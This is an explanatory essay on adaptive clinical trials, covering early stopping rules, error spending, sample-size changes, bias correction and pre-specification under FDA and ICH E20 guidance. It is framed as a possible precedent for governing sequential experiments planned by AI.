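# Adaptive clinical trials as a precedent for governing sequential experiments planned by AI

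## What is an adaptive clinical trial?

An adaptive clinical trial is a medical experiment that can change while it runs, under rules written before it starts. These rules set out which features of the trial may change, when someone will review the accumulating results, and which results will lead to which change. Such a trial may stop early, enroll more patients than planned, or drop a treatment that is doing badly. Most trials that use these designs test drugs, though Thorlund, Haggstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Key design considerations for adaptive clinical trials*, observed that the approach was spreading.

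An experimenter who picks the next step after seeing the last result has a lot of discretion. She can stop when the data happen to favor the treatment, or keep recruiting until they do, and the final result may mislead even if she acted in good faith. Medicine has spent decades learning to govern that discretion without eliminating it. AI systems now also plan experiments in sequence, choosing each one based on the results so far, and it is an open question how much of medicine's practice would work for them.

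### A trial with a fixed plan

Suppose that 40% of patients with some infection recover within 30 days on the standard treatment, and a company is testing a new drug that it hopes will raise the figure to 50%. As the trial's *sponsor*, the company is responsible for it. The trial has two *arms*: patients in one receive the new drug, and patients in the other, the control arm, receive the standard treatment. Patients are assigned to an arm at random. Without randomization, doctors might give the new drug to their healthier patients, which would make it look more effective than it is. Where practicable, the trial is also blinded, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving which treatment. Blinding keeps hopes about the new drug from influencing patients' care or the assessment of their recovery.

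The trial's written plan, the protocol, names a primary endpoint, which is the outcome on which the verdict will rest (here, recovery within 30 days). It also fixes the number of patients, and that number comes from a calculation about two possible mistakes. A *type I error* is a false positive: the trial concludes that the drug works when it does not. In FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the typical limit on the probability of this error is 2.5%. The opposite mistake is to miss a drug that does work. *Power* is the probability of avoiding that mistake when the true effect has a stated size, and the sponsor in the example wants 90%. A standard approximation then gives the number of patients for each arm:

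n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 515

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error limit and the 1.28 to the 90% power. The middle bracket measures how much recovery rates vary by chance, and the divisor is the square of the improvement the sponsor hopes for. The trial therefore needs about 1,030 patients. That number depends heavily on the sponsor's guess about the improvement, which is what the trial is meant to measure. If the sponsor had hoped for 45% recovery instead of 50%, the trial would have needed about 4,100 patients (2,050 in each arm), roughly four times as many.

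In the conventional version, the sponsor recruits 1,030 patients, waits for the last one to reach day 30, and only then compares the arms. Outside experts may watch for signs of harm during the trial, but the sponsor doesn't change the design based on how well the drug is working.

### The same trial with one planned look

Now suppose the protocol adds a single *interim analysis*, a planned look at the results before the trial is complete. It takes place when half the patients, about 257 in each arm, have reached day 30. An independent data monitoring committee (IDMC), made up of experts from outside the company, compares the two arms and follows a rule in the protocol. If the new drug leads by 12 percentage points or more, the trial stops and the drug has succeeded. If the new drug is level or behind, the committee recommends abandoning the trial. If it leads by less than 12 points, recruitment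 continues to 1,030 patients.

The 12-point threshold is deliberately higher than the lead of about 6 points that would be enough at the end of the full trial. Early results vary widely, and two chances to succeed at the ordinary standard would produce more false positives than one.

The sponsor needs fewer patients on average. If the drug is exactly as good as hoped, the halfway lead reaches 12 points in about three trials out of ten, and the average number of patients falls from 1,030 to roughly 870. If the drug is no better than the standard treatment, half of trials end at the midpoint, and the average is about 770. Statisticians call this average, taken over many imagined repetitions of the same trial, the expected sample size. It is one of a design's *operating characteristics*, along with its error rates and its power.

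The interim look can reduce enrollment only if its results arrive before recruitment ends. If the company could recruit all 1,030 patients in three weeks, all of them would be in the trial before the first half had reached day 30, and stopping early would not reduce enrollment. A trial that stops at 515 patients also records fewer side effects than one that runs to 1,030, and FDA warns that an adaptive design can have a smaller expected size but a larger maximum size than a comparable fixed one.

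### What counts as adaptive

The most recent official definition comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body in which drug regulators and the industry agree on common guidelines. Its draft guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), defines an adaptive design as one that "allows for prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol must set out the possible changes before the trial begins, which is called *pre-specification*. An *adaptation rule*, such as the 12-point rule above, states how an interim result leads to a change.

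ICH's definition of an adaptive trial leaves out changes that nobody planned. Suppose the committee in the invented trial finds unexpected liver damage among older patients and proposes to exclude them from then on. The sponsor may be right to agree, but the change would not make the trial adaptive. Neither would a change based entirely on outside news, such as a rival's published results, or routine checks on recruitment, data quality and the number of patients who withdraw. The E20 draft does not ban any of these. It leaves them out because its subject is change that outsiders could have examined before any results existed. Outsiders can examine planned changes in some depth because, as Thorlund and colleagues point out, sponsors work out their decision rules by simulating the trial on a computer before the first patient enrols.

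### What a trial can adapt

Six kinds of adaptation account for most designs. The named trials in this list are examples that FDA chose for its 2019 guidance.

- A trial can stop early, because the treatment has already proved itself or has little prospect of doing so; PARADIGM-HF, a trial of a heart-failure drug, stopped for success at the last of its three planned looks.
- It can change its sample size when an assumption behind the original calculation looks wrong, as a trial of the drug eliprodil for severe head injury did when it went from 400 patients to 450.
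- It can narrow its population to a group that seems to benefit more, for instance patients with a particular genetic marker.
- It can select among treatments, as a trial of a vaccine against human papillomavirus did by starting with three dose formulations and using an interim analysis to choose one.
- It can shift the allocation of patients, so that newcomers have a better than even chance of joining the arm with the better results so far (*response-adaptive randomization*, or RAR).
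- It can add arms, so that a new treatment enters a trial already under way, an option that the planners of PREVAIL II, a trial of the Ebola treatment ZMapp, wrote into their design.

ICH's E20 draft has a section on each of the first five adaptations but none on adding arms. Adding arms is still established enough to appear in the table of adaptations in *The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a guideline for reporting adaptive trials.

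The examples differ in how much someone had to know about the results to adapt the trial. In the eliprodil trial, the right sample size depended on how patients on placebo would fare after six months, and the planners were unsure of this. They adjusted the sample size using the pooled outcomes of all patients, so the adjustment gave no hint of whether the drug was working. PARADIGM-HF's planners scheduled interim analyses after a third, a half and two thirds of the expected deaths and hospital admissions, to check whether one arm was doing better than the other. Someone has to see the comparison in such a trial, but it should not be the people running it. ICH worries that doctors who hear of a disappointing early result may take it as proof of failure, recruit fewer patients and make less effort to keep the ones they have. An IDMC therefore reviews the comparison instead.

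Interim looks can also be much more frequent than in PARADIGM-HF. The PREVAIL II team planned one after every two patients, but could not act on the results until each group had 12. Nobody can predict how many patients there will be in an Ebola outbreak, so a team that waited for a fixed total might never reach an answer.

How freely a trial may adapt depends on how its result will be used. A *confirmatory* trial supplies the evidence on which a regulator approves a treatment. An *exploratory* trial comes earlier and identifies which dose, patients and outcome measure to use in a confirmatory trial. In confirmatory trials, ICH wants adaptations to be few, simple and individually justified. It also warns sponsors against using an adaptive confirmatory trial as a substitute for proper earlier work on dosage. In exploratory trials, it accepts more adaptations, and the protocol may sometimes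 describe general principles instead of an exact rule. ICH is more lenient here because a separate trial will usually check the finding, so a false lead wastes time and money rather than putting a useless drug on the market, as a false positive in a confirmatory trial can.

### From Thompson's rule to the E20 draft

In 1933, William R. Thompson of Yale proposed that doctors comparing two treatments should use the results so far to decide how to assign the next patients. For example, if the evidence makes it 70% likely that treatment A is better, 70% of the next patients should receive A. Response-adaptive randomization descends from this proposal.

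Early stopping has a different origin. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald, at Columbia University, worked on testing munitions, where each test costs money and often destroys the item. In his sequential test, the inspector calculates after each observation how probable the data are if the batch is good, divided by how probable they are if it is bad, and stops as soon as this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. This method is hard to use in clinical trials because patients take months to show a result and unblinding the data after each one is impractical. In the late 1970s, Stuart Pocock, and then Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, developed versions that analyse the data only a few times, once per group of patients. These *group sequential* designs, of which the invented trial above is one, became the most familiar kind of adaptive trial.

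Regulators at first treated the wider family of adaptive designs with some caution. In its 2010 draft guidance, *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics*, FDA separated designs it considered generally well understood from those whose properties were less well understood. It placed group sequential trials in the first class and put response-adaptive randomization, dose selection, changes to sample size based on the apparent effect, and narrowing the population in the second. It advised sponsors to gain experience with the less familiar methods in exploratory studies. FDA dropped this classification in its final 2019 guidance and instead grouped designs by whether an adaptation uses a comparison between arms.

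Other regions had their own documents. In a November 2019 concept paper, ICH (2019) complained that definitions were sometimes inconsistent and that there were no common principles, which made it hard to plan one trial for several countries. The timetable that Dragalin (2020) presented planned a draft for November 2021 and a final guideline for 2023, but ICH did not endorse the draft until June 2025. FDA released it for comment that September. Use of adaptive designs had also grown slowly, and *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives many clinicians' unfamiliarity with them as one major reason.

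The three texts show regulators accepting more kinds of changes to a trial but becoming stricter about when those changes must be planned. Most of the adaptations that FDA called "less well understood" in 2010 appear in the 2025 text as common types. One exception is choosing the primary endpoint midway, which has no section of its own in the newer text. In 2010, FDA still counted a plan as prospective if it was introduced after the trial had started, provided that everyone involved was still blind to the results. The 2019 guidance called for a plan before the start "in nearly all situations", and ICH's definition has no such qualifier.

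The existing regional guidance stays valid until ICH agrees on a final version of the E20 draft. ICH's assembly adopted an annex to its guideline on good clinical practice in June 2026, but *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) does not list E20 among the guidelines adopted or advancing.

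## How can a trial change course without raising its false-positive rate?

Suppose the drug in the invented trial has no effect. The sponsor compares the two arms five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stops at the first significant difference. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, so a single comparison would show a false difference in 5% of trials, half of them in the drug's favor. Five comparisons raise that rate to about 14%. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this in 1969, and Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, reached the same figure by simulating 10,000 trials. In a two-page note in 1974, McPherson showed that ten comparisons raise the rate to nearly 20%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit that note with explaining the problem to doctors.

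Early results swing widely. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial in which both treatments succeed 30% of the time. After 143 patients in each arm, one arm was ahead by 16 successes, an 11-point difference that was significant by the usual test but had not been one patient per arm earlier. At the end of the trial the lead was still 16 successes, but the difference was only 4.5 points and nowhere near significant. A sponsor free to stop at any interim look would have stopped when the difference was significant and reported a false positive.

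### Stricter thresholds at each look

The obvious remedy is a harder test at each look. The test uses a number called Z, the observed difference divided by its standard error (roughly, the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce). With one analysis, Z must reach 1.96 in either direction. Pocock's 1977 design replaces 1.96 with a single higher value for every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design starts with a very high value and lowers it at each look. At look k out of K, the threshold is a constant multiplied by √(K/k). DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give the constants for five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%. The table uses them to show the lead the new drug would need in the invented trial of 1,030 patients.

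| Look | Patients so far | Pocock: Z (lead in points) | O'Brien–Fleming: Z (lead in points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | 2.41 (16.7) | 4.56 (31.6) |
| 2 | 412 | 2.41 (11.8) | 3.23 (15.8) |
| 3 | 618 | 2.41 (9.6) | 2.63 (10.5) |
| 4 | 824 | 2.41 (8.4) | 2.28 (7.9) |
| 5 | 1,030 | 2.41 (7.5) | 2.04 (6.3) |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. A final lead of 7 points would fail, though about 6 is enough in a trial with only one analysis. Skovlund found that a trial planned for 80% power has only 72% with five Pocock looks, unless the sponsor raises the maximum enrollment by about a fifth. O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds barely reduce power, because the last one is close to 1.96. For two looks, their thresholds are 2.80 and 1.98, or leads of about 12 and 6 points. The halfway rule in the invented trial is roughly theirs.

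The choice of stopping limit can change when a trial ends. Skovlund took a finished study of 350 breast cancer patients, which compared the drug tamoxifen with no hormone treatment, and asked what would have happened with analyses after 4, 7 and 10 years. At 4 years the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equal) was 0.011. Pocock's limit for three looks is 0.022, so under that rule the trial would have stopped with 266 patients enrolled. O'Brien and Fleming's limit at that point is 0.0006, so under theirs the trial would have continued until the 7-year analysis and stopped then. Skovlund prefers the later stop for survival studies, because survival curves that separate early sometimes cross later on.

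### Looks that do not keep to a schedule

Both designs assume that the looks come at equal intervals, which is hard for committees to arrange. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, a study of the drug propranolol in 3,837 patients, used O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for seven planned looks. At the sixth, Z was 2.82 against a threshold of 2.23, and the monitoring board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the board had met on calendar dates and that deaths had not accumulated evenly between meetings. DeMets and Lan also recall a more awkward question: what if the board had added a meeting between the fifth and the sixth?

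Lan and DeMets's answer, published in 1983, treats the 5% as a budget. The protocol contains a function that gives the share of the budget the trial may have used by the time it has collected a fraction t of its planned information, which means patients or, in a survival study, deaths. One such function imitates O'Brien and Fleming:

α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(1.96 ÷ √t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The function allows a cumulative false-positive probability of almost zero at the start, 0.56% by the halfway point and the full 5% at the end. At the first look, the threshold for Z is 1.96 ÷ √t, or 2.77 if the board meets halfway through and 3.10 if it meets 40% of the way through. For each later look, a computer finds the threshold that brings the cumulative probability up to the permitted amount, taking account of earlier looks. The sponsor must fix the function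 in advance but not the number of looks or their dates.

A board could abuse this freedom by calling an extra meeting a month after seeing a result just short of the threshold. FDA warns against choosing dates by the results because it can raise the false-positive rate. The size of the increase depends on the spending function. According to DeMets and Lan, the most determined abuse could double the rate, but with the functions in common use, even calculated attempts raised it no more than accidents of scheduling might. FDA still wants an approximate schedule, and wants any change to it to depend on something unrelated to the treatment effect, such as slow enrollment. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) covers other tests, which stay valid whenever the experimenter stops. If the dates are known in advance, though, a trial can often use tighter thresholds, as *On Bayesian Sequential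 Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) points out for one Bayesian method.

### Resizing a trial after seeing the effect

Error spending does not account for a change in the trial's size based on the effect observed so far. The E20 draft warns that such a change can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis does not adjust for it.

A conventional analysis pools all the patients, so each stage counts in proportion to its size. Anyone who sets the size of the second stage after seeing the first therefore also decides how much the first will count. Suppose the useless drug looks good by chance, with Z = 1.9 halfway through the trial. If the second half goes ahead as planned, with 515 patients, the chance that the final Z exceeds 1.96 is 19%. If the sponsor enrolls only 33 more patients, the first-stage result is hardly diluted and the chance is 31%. After a poor start, the sponsor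 would instead enroll so many new patients that the first stage hardly mattered. A sponsor who always chose the second-stage size with the best chance of a significant result would raise the one-sided error from 2.5% to about 6.2%. Halving the usual significance level, a standard correction for two tests, would still leave the error at about 3.3%.

That is a worst case. Reaching it would require, for example, adding some 7,400 patients after a first half at Z = 0.5. No sponsor would pay for that on such evidence, so realistic rules raise the false-positive rate less. The problem also does not arise in the same way in a trial like the eliprodil study, which set its new size from pooled outcomes without comparing the arms.

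In 1994 Peter Bauer and Karl Köhne published a method that lets a trial change its sample size based on the effect seen at an interim analysis. The statistician calculates a p-value for each stage from that stage's patients alone, then combines the two with a formula specified in the protocol. Bauer and Köhne's formula, described in *Adaptive designs based on the truncated product method*, multiplies the p-values. If the drug is useless, the p-value from a new group of patients is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the group's size or why that size was chosen, so the distribution of the product is known in advance. For two stages and a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the product must be no more than 0.0038 for the result to be significant.

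The inverse normal method adds Z values instead:

Z = w₁Z₁ + w₂Z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

The protocol fixes the weights w₁ and w₂. Take equal weights, so that each is 1/√2, and suppose the first stage gives Z₁ = 1.5. That is promising but not convincing, and the committee recommends tripling the second stage. The new patients, analyzed alone, give Z₂ = 1.4. The combined result is (1.5 + 1.4) ÷ √2 = 2.05, above 1.96, and the trial succeeds. The test is valid even though someone chose the size of the second stage after seeing Z₁. For a useless drug, Z₂ follows the same bell curve whether the stage has 50 patients or 5,000, and the weights have not moved. (If the trial could also have declared success at the first stage, the thresholds for two looks would replace the single 1.96.)

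The formula must be fixed beforehand. In the same example, the one-sided p-values for 1.5 and 1.4 are 0.067 and 0.081, and the trial fails Bauer and Köhne's test because their product is 0.0054. A sponsor who could choose between the two formulas after seeing the data would have two chances to succeed.

Fixed weights also waste some information when the trial changes a lot. If the second stage triples in size, each patient in it counts only about 58% as much as a first-stage patient, although their outcomes are equally informative.

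Choosing among treatments can also produce a false positive, because the best of several useless doses will look good by luck. *Simultaneous confidence intervals that are compatible with closed testing in adaptive designs* addresses this by applying the combination formula to several hypotheses at once. If a trial tests two doses, the sponsor may claim that dose A works only after rejecting the hypothesis that A is useless and also the hypothesis that both doses are useless. With this method, the committee can use the first-stage results to drop a dose, change the number of patients, or change how they are divided between the arms.

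### Fixing the rule or fixing the inference

Some of these methods control the false-positive rate only if people follow the adaptation rule. Others set in advance how the evidence will be combined and let people decide what to change.

A *binding* rule for abandoning a trial belongs to the first sort. If the invented trial had to end whenever the new drug was level or behind at halfway, no useless drug could start badly and still pass the final test by chance. Because the rule would prevent those false positives, the sponsor could lower the final threshold slightly. The reduction would be tiny in this trial, since only about 3 useless drugs in 10,000 would be level or behind at halfway and still pass. FDA says it will likely treat a trial that continues past a binding rule as having failed to show efficacy, whatever the final result. With a *non-binding* rule, the statistician calculates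 the error as though the trial could never stop for lack of benefit, so a committee can override the rule without raising the false-positive rate.

A committee has less discretion over thresholds for success. If it declares success at Z = 2.5 when the threshold is 2.63, the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay within 5%, however persuasive the other evidence seems.

Combination tests allow the most flexibility. Posch, Brannath and Bauer (2005), in *Promises and Limitations of Flexible Designs*, told a workshop of FDA and industry statisticians that the modifications "need not be specified in advance" for the type I error to stay under control, so a committee can respond to something nobody foresaw. The E20 draft gives the example of a trial that will choose between two doses by efficacy. At the interim analysis both doses work about equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected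 safety problem. If the method requires strict adherence to the planned rule, the committee must choose between a valid test and a sensible dose. The draft generally recommends methods that avoid this choice, and asks that the plan list the factors that might justify departing from the rule.

It still recommends putting the expected rule in writing, even though the error rate no longer depends on it. Nobody can calculate a trial's power or expected size without knowing what its committee will probably do, and the committee needs to understand and accept its task before results arrive. If the committee departs from the rule under a combination test, the false-positive rate stays at 2.5%, but the sponsor's earlier calculations of power and expected size may no longer be right.

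The formula, its weights and the set of hypotheses under test have to stay fixed. The method also fails if someone looks at half of the second stage's data and then resizes that stage again, unless the plan treats the remaining patients as a new stage with its own weight.

### Estimates that come out too high

A trial can keep its false-positive rate at 2.5% and still give a misleading estimate of how well the drug works. Suppose the drug in the invented trial really improves recovery by 10 percentage points. The trial stops for success at halfway only if the observed lead is at least 12 points, so every run that stops this way overestimates the effect, with an average estimate of nearly 15 points. Runs that continue had a weaker first half, and their estimates average about 9 points. The average across all possible runs is about 10.7 points.

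Conditional bias is the error within one group of outcomes, such as the trials that stopped early, and unconditional bias is the error across all runs. The difference between them explains much of a long disagreement among statisticians. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2022) cites some who worry that exaggerated results will send ineffective treatments into further trials, and others who think that group sequential trials that stop early are not materially biased. One group argues that reviewers who pool many trials should include the ones that stopped early, because leaving them out causes substantial bias. If the invented trial were run many times, a reviewer who left out the early stoppers would see mostly results near 9 and conclude that the drug was weaker than it is. But a doctor who reads about a single trial that stopped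 early has no other results to average with it.

Underestimating a treatment effect can also do harm. Robertson and colleagues describe a reanalysis of GUSTO, a trial that did not stop early, in which the estimated effect may have been too low and the therapy may have looked less cost-effective than it was. When a trial does stop early, its final estimate is a weak check on the interim one if most of the patients are counted in both. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after stroke stopped early on the results of the first 174 patients to complete 90 days of follow-up, a quarter of the planned total. Ciolino and colleagues report that the odds ratio in favor of the procedure was 2.24 at that point and 2.28 in the final analysis of all 221 randomized patients, but 174 of those 221 were in both analyses.

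Selection inflates estimates in a similar way. If two equally good doses are each given to 257 patients and the committee keeps the one with the higher recovery rate, that dose's observed rate will overstate its true rate by about 1.8 percentage points on average. Adding data from an equally large second stage halves the overstatement. The overstatement grows with the number of doses. According to the E20 draft, it occurs even if the committee chooses the dose by another measure that predicts the primary endpoint.

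*Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) separates corrections that aim to remove the bias from those that only reduce it. The statistician John Whitehead's adjustment only reduces it. The adjusted estimate is the true effect at which the trial design would, on average, produce the observed estimate. If the invented trial stops halfway with a lead of 14 points, the adjusted estimate is about 13, because a true effect of 13 would produce an average estimate of about 14 over all runs of this design.

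That correction is small, and it addresses only the unconditional bias. Applying the same logic only to trials that stop early gives an estimate of about 6 points, because a drug with a true effect of 6 would show an average lead of 14 in the few trials that it won at halfway. Both calculations are legitimate, but a sponsor would prefer the first because it gives a larger estimate. Robertson and colleagues found in their simulations that different corrections can disagree noticeably for a particular trial, and they want the statistical plan to name the method before the results come in.

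## What must be settled before the first patient is enrolled?

A sponsor should choose more than a correction for bias before any results exist. For confirmatory trials, FDA's E20 draft lists the number and timing of the interim analyses, the type of adaptation, the statistics the committee will receive, the rule the sponsor expects to follow, the method of the primary analysis, and the measures for keeping interim results from people they could influence. The sponsor has to state and justify these choices.

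None of this is legally binding. In FDA's 2019 guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a sponsor may propose another approach. Ignoring the advice is still risky because the same agency will later judge the trial. The E20 text may also change. A final version does not seem to have appeared by November 2026, when ICH adopted a guideline on stability testing, according to RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*.

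The two documents set different deadlines for the plan. Suppose 300 patients have joined the invented trial, nobody has compared the arms, and the sponsor now adds an interim analysis to the protocol. FDA's 2019 definition of "prospective" covers any change planned before the first comparative analysis, so this one could qualify as an exception. Under ICH's definition it comes too late, because the trial has started. The statistical argument favors FDA's version, since a sponsor who knows nothing about the results cannot tailor the plan to them. But the sponsor then has to convince a regulator that nobody had compared the arms, which would be unnecessary if the plan predated the first patient. Hiding the treatment names is not enough, because FDA counts an analysis as comparative even if it labels the arms only A and B.

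### Timing, size and candidates

Suppose the sponsor is testing two promising doses of the drug against the standard treatment, with one arm for each, and the committee will drop one dose at an interim analysis. Suppose also that the true recovery rates are 50% on one dose and 45% on the other. If the committee does the analysis after 50 patients per arm and keeps the dose with the higher observed recovery rate, it has about a 69% chance of keeping the better dose. If it waits for 257 patients per arm, the chance rises to about 87%, but more patients receive the worse dose in the meantime. ICH asks sponsors to calculate the probability of choosing correctly before they set the date of the interim analysis.

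Safety also limits how early a trial can stop for success. A new vaccine goes to healthy people, and a drug for a chronic but mild condition may be taken for decades, so regulators expect a minimum number of patients and a minimum length of follow-up, however good the early efficacy results are. According to ICH, early stopping is more common when there are compelling ethical reasons, such as when the primary endpoint is survival. Even then, ICH expects both the size of the effect and the strength of the evidence to be highly persuasive.

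If the trial can change its size, the plan sets a minimum and a maximum number of patients. The minimum ensures that the trial collects enough safety data. The maximum matters because a larger trial can reach statistical significance with a smaller effect. With 1,030 patients, the new drug needs a final lead of about 6 percentage points, but with 2,060 it needs only about 4.3. ICH therefore asks the sponsor to judge beforehand which effects would matter to patients and whether they would justify exposing more people to an experimental treatment.

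The sponsor also has to list every treatment and patient group that the committee might select. For each candidate, the plan defines the estimand, which is exactly what the trial will estimate, including the treatment, the patients and the outcome. The committee can then choose between two listed doses, but it can't switch the trial to an unlisted group, such as women under 40, because the drug seems to work well in them at the halfway point. If the groups depend on a measurement, such as a protein level in the blood, the sponsor has to justify the cutoff in advance.

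If a trial may narrow its population to a subgroup, its plan also needs a rule for what happens if it keeps enrolling everyone. Suppose half the patients carry a genetic marker, and the drug raises their recovery rate by 14 percentage points but does nothing for the rest. The average improvement is 7 points, enough for a significant result in the whole population, yet half the people who later received the drug would gain nothing from it. ICH wants the plan to specify what result in patients without the marker would support a claim that the drug benefits everyone.

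The sponsor needs a plan for the care of any patients who are taking a dose when the committee drops it. Other patients will enroll before a decision to stop the trial but reach their endpoint after it. ICH wants the sponsor to report both the interim result and the result that includes these patients. If the estimated effect differs much between the two, the sponsor has to look for an explanation, and the trial may become hard to interpret.

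### How firmly the rule binds

The E20 draft calls the adaptation rule "anticipated". The rule must always be in writing, but the committee does not always have to follow it. FDA had already accepted in its final 2019 guidance that a committee's recommendations may deviate from the anticipated algorithm, as Pink Sheet's *Adaptive Clinical Trials* reported at the time. ICH prefers methods that tolerate such departures for trials that involve selecting treatments, narrowing the population, or changing the sample size after the effect has been observed.

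With those methods, the division between plan and judgment looks roughly like this:

| Decision | Fixed before the trial | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for success | The threshold, or the spending function that generates it | Whether to carry on after crossing it, for example to collect safety data |
| Stop for lack of benefit | An anticipated rule, normally non-binding | Whether to follow the rule |
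| Choose a dose or population | The candidates, the combination method and an anticipated rule | Which candidates to keep |
| Resize from the observed effect | Minimum, maximum, stage weights and an anticipated rule | The size within those limits |
| Resize from pooled outcomes | The rule for calculating the new size | Very little |

The last row is strict for a different reason from the first. A sponsor who resizes a trial from pooled outcomes, as in the eliprodil study, claims that nobody used the comparison between arms. An exact rule supports that claim because anyone can apply it to the pooled figures and check the new size. If the sponsor had used judgment instead, a skeptic could suspect that somebody had seen the comparison and enlarged the trial to rescue a promising drug.

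ICH says that the decision to stop for lack of benefit usually isn't algorithmic. A drug with a disappointing effect on the primary endpoint may have fewer side effects than the standard treatment, or may do well on another outcome that patients care about. A non-binding rule lets the committee weigh these benefits, but the sponsor gives up the slightly lower final threshold that a binding rule would permit.

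That sacrifice is small in the invented trial, even under a much harsher rule. Suppose the rule were to stop the trial unless the new drug led by at least 3 points at halfway. If the trial continued anyway, about 25 in every 10,000 useless drugs would fall short of that lead and still pass the final test. Making the rule binding would exclude them, so the final threshold for Z could fall by about 0.05, but the trial would gain less than one percentage point of power.

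A stronger objection to loose rules is that a committee that often overrides the stopping rule can undo the reduction in average trial size that justified the design. If the committee never stopped the hypothetical trial for lack of benefit, the average enrollment with a useless drug would rise from about 770 patients to nearly 1,030.

Unwritten decision rules can also prevent statisticians from correcting bias in the estimated treatment effect. Whitehead's correction and others like it average over all the ways the trial could have gone, which requires knowing what the committee would have done in each case. If the committee would have kept a different dose for reasons nobody wrote down, no one can calculate that average. A combination test still controls the false-positive rate when the committee uses such discretion, but it does not correct the estimate.

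Loose rules also make a committee harder to check. If a plan allows departures for "benefit-risk considerations" without further detail, almost any decision complies with it, and an outsider cannot tell a planned choice from an improvised one. The regulator can then predict little about the trial from its pre-specified rules.

ICH bases its case for flexibility on the trial with an unexpected safety problem at the higher of two doses, where following an efficacy rule could send hundreds more patients to the more dangerous dose. A longer rule would not fully solve this, because its writers would have to anticipate every kind of harm and say how much efficacy would outweigh each one. It therefore matters a lot how specifically the plan describes the possible reasons for departing from the rule. An outsider would know what to expect from "serious liver damage on the higher dose" but not from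 "overall benefit and risk."

Some methods are valid only if the committee follows the planned rules exactly. ICH does not forbid these methods, but it asks the sponsor to document in the protocol how important adherence is, so that the committee knows before its first meeting that using its discretion would invalidate the test.

### The burden of justification

ICH asks sponsors for a "clear and compelling justification" for using an adaptive design. The justification should start from the needs of the clinical setting and compare the proposed design with alternatives, including a non-adaptive one. The comparison covers power, expected sample size and the reliability of the interim decisions, and it relies on simulation for complicated designs.

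*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that drug companies and European industry groups praised the guideline overall but objected to having to justify adaptive designs, because this seemed to take more effort than justifying non-adaptive ones. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs*, the trade association ACRO said that the lack of an international guideline had held back innovative research and that this one brought clarity.

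The companies have a point about unequal treatment, since a fixed design also depends on a guess about how well the drug works. If the drug raises recovery only to 45%, the fixed trial of 1,030 patients has about a 37% chance of success instead of 90%, and the design doesn't allow for a correction. An adaptive trial might reveal the problem halfway through. A regulator that demands a comparison of designs from the sponsor of an adaptive trial could reasonably ask the sponsor of a fixed trial for one too.

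ICH would reply that adaptation creates risks that a fixed trial doesn't have, such as those that arise when somebody sees results while patients are still enrolling. How much justification an adaptation needs depends on the design. ICH accepts that a single carefully planned interim analysis may add minimal uncertainty if the trial has proper stopping rules, enough safety data and an IDMC. The companies' complaint is strongest for trials like this. It is weaker for a trial that may change its dose, population and size together, because an odd result could have several causes that a regulator would struggle to separate. FDA had also warned sponsors in 2019 that planning adaptations can delay the start of a trial, so some of the extra effort comes from the designs themselves.

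### Who sees the results

A rule is of little use if the people applying it have a stake in the result. In the invented trial, the halfway data would first go to an independent statistical group, which knows who received each treatment and prepares a report. ICH wants this group to have no members on the monitoring committee and no other work on the trial, and prefers that its statisticians come from outside the sponsor. The statistician who will write the sponsor's final analysis therefore never handles the interim comparison.

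The report goes to the independent data monitoring committee (IDMC). Many confirmatory trials already have one to monitor patients' safety, and it can also take responsibility for the adaptations. If a trial has no IDMC, the sponsor can set one up for this purpose. Its members need the expertise to make the decisions in the plan, and at least one must be a statistician experienced in interim monitoring and the relevant methods. A charter covers the contents of the reports, the timing of meetings, confidentiality and how the committee reaches its recommendations. The committee generally sees efficacy and safety data together so that it can notice, for example, if the more effective dose is also the more dangerous one.

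The committee only makes recommendations, which go to designated people at the sponsor who are separate from the team running the trial. In most cases, they should be able to act on a recommendation such as "continue" or "enroll 1,600 patients" without seeing any results. If the committee recommends stopping early, the sponsor may receive the main efficacy and safety results, because it has to decide whether to end the trial.

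This arrangement works only if the sponsor and the committee have agreed on a great deal beforehand. The sponsor will receive a single number and no explanation, so it has to trust that the committee understands the anticipated rule. ICH therefore asks the sponsor to go through the rule with the committee before the trial and confirm that the committee agrees with it. A committee member who thinks the threshold for abandoning the drug is too harsh should object then, before anyone knows how changing it would affect the outcome.

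Sponsors can ask for wider access to interim results. ICH requires them to have a compelling reason, give access to as few people as possible, keep those people out of the conduct of the trial, and record in detail who saw which data. When the trial ends, regulators use this record to judge whether knowledge of the results could have affected the trial.

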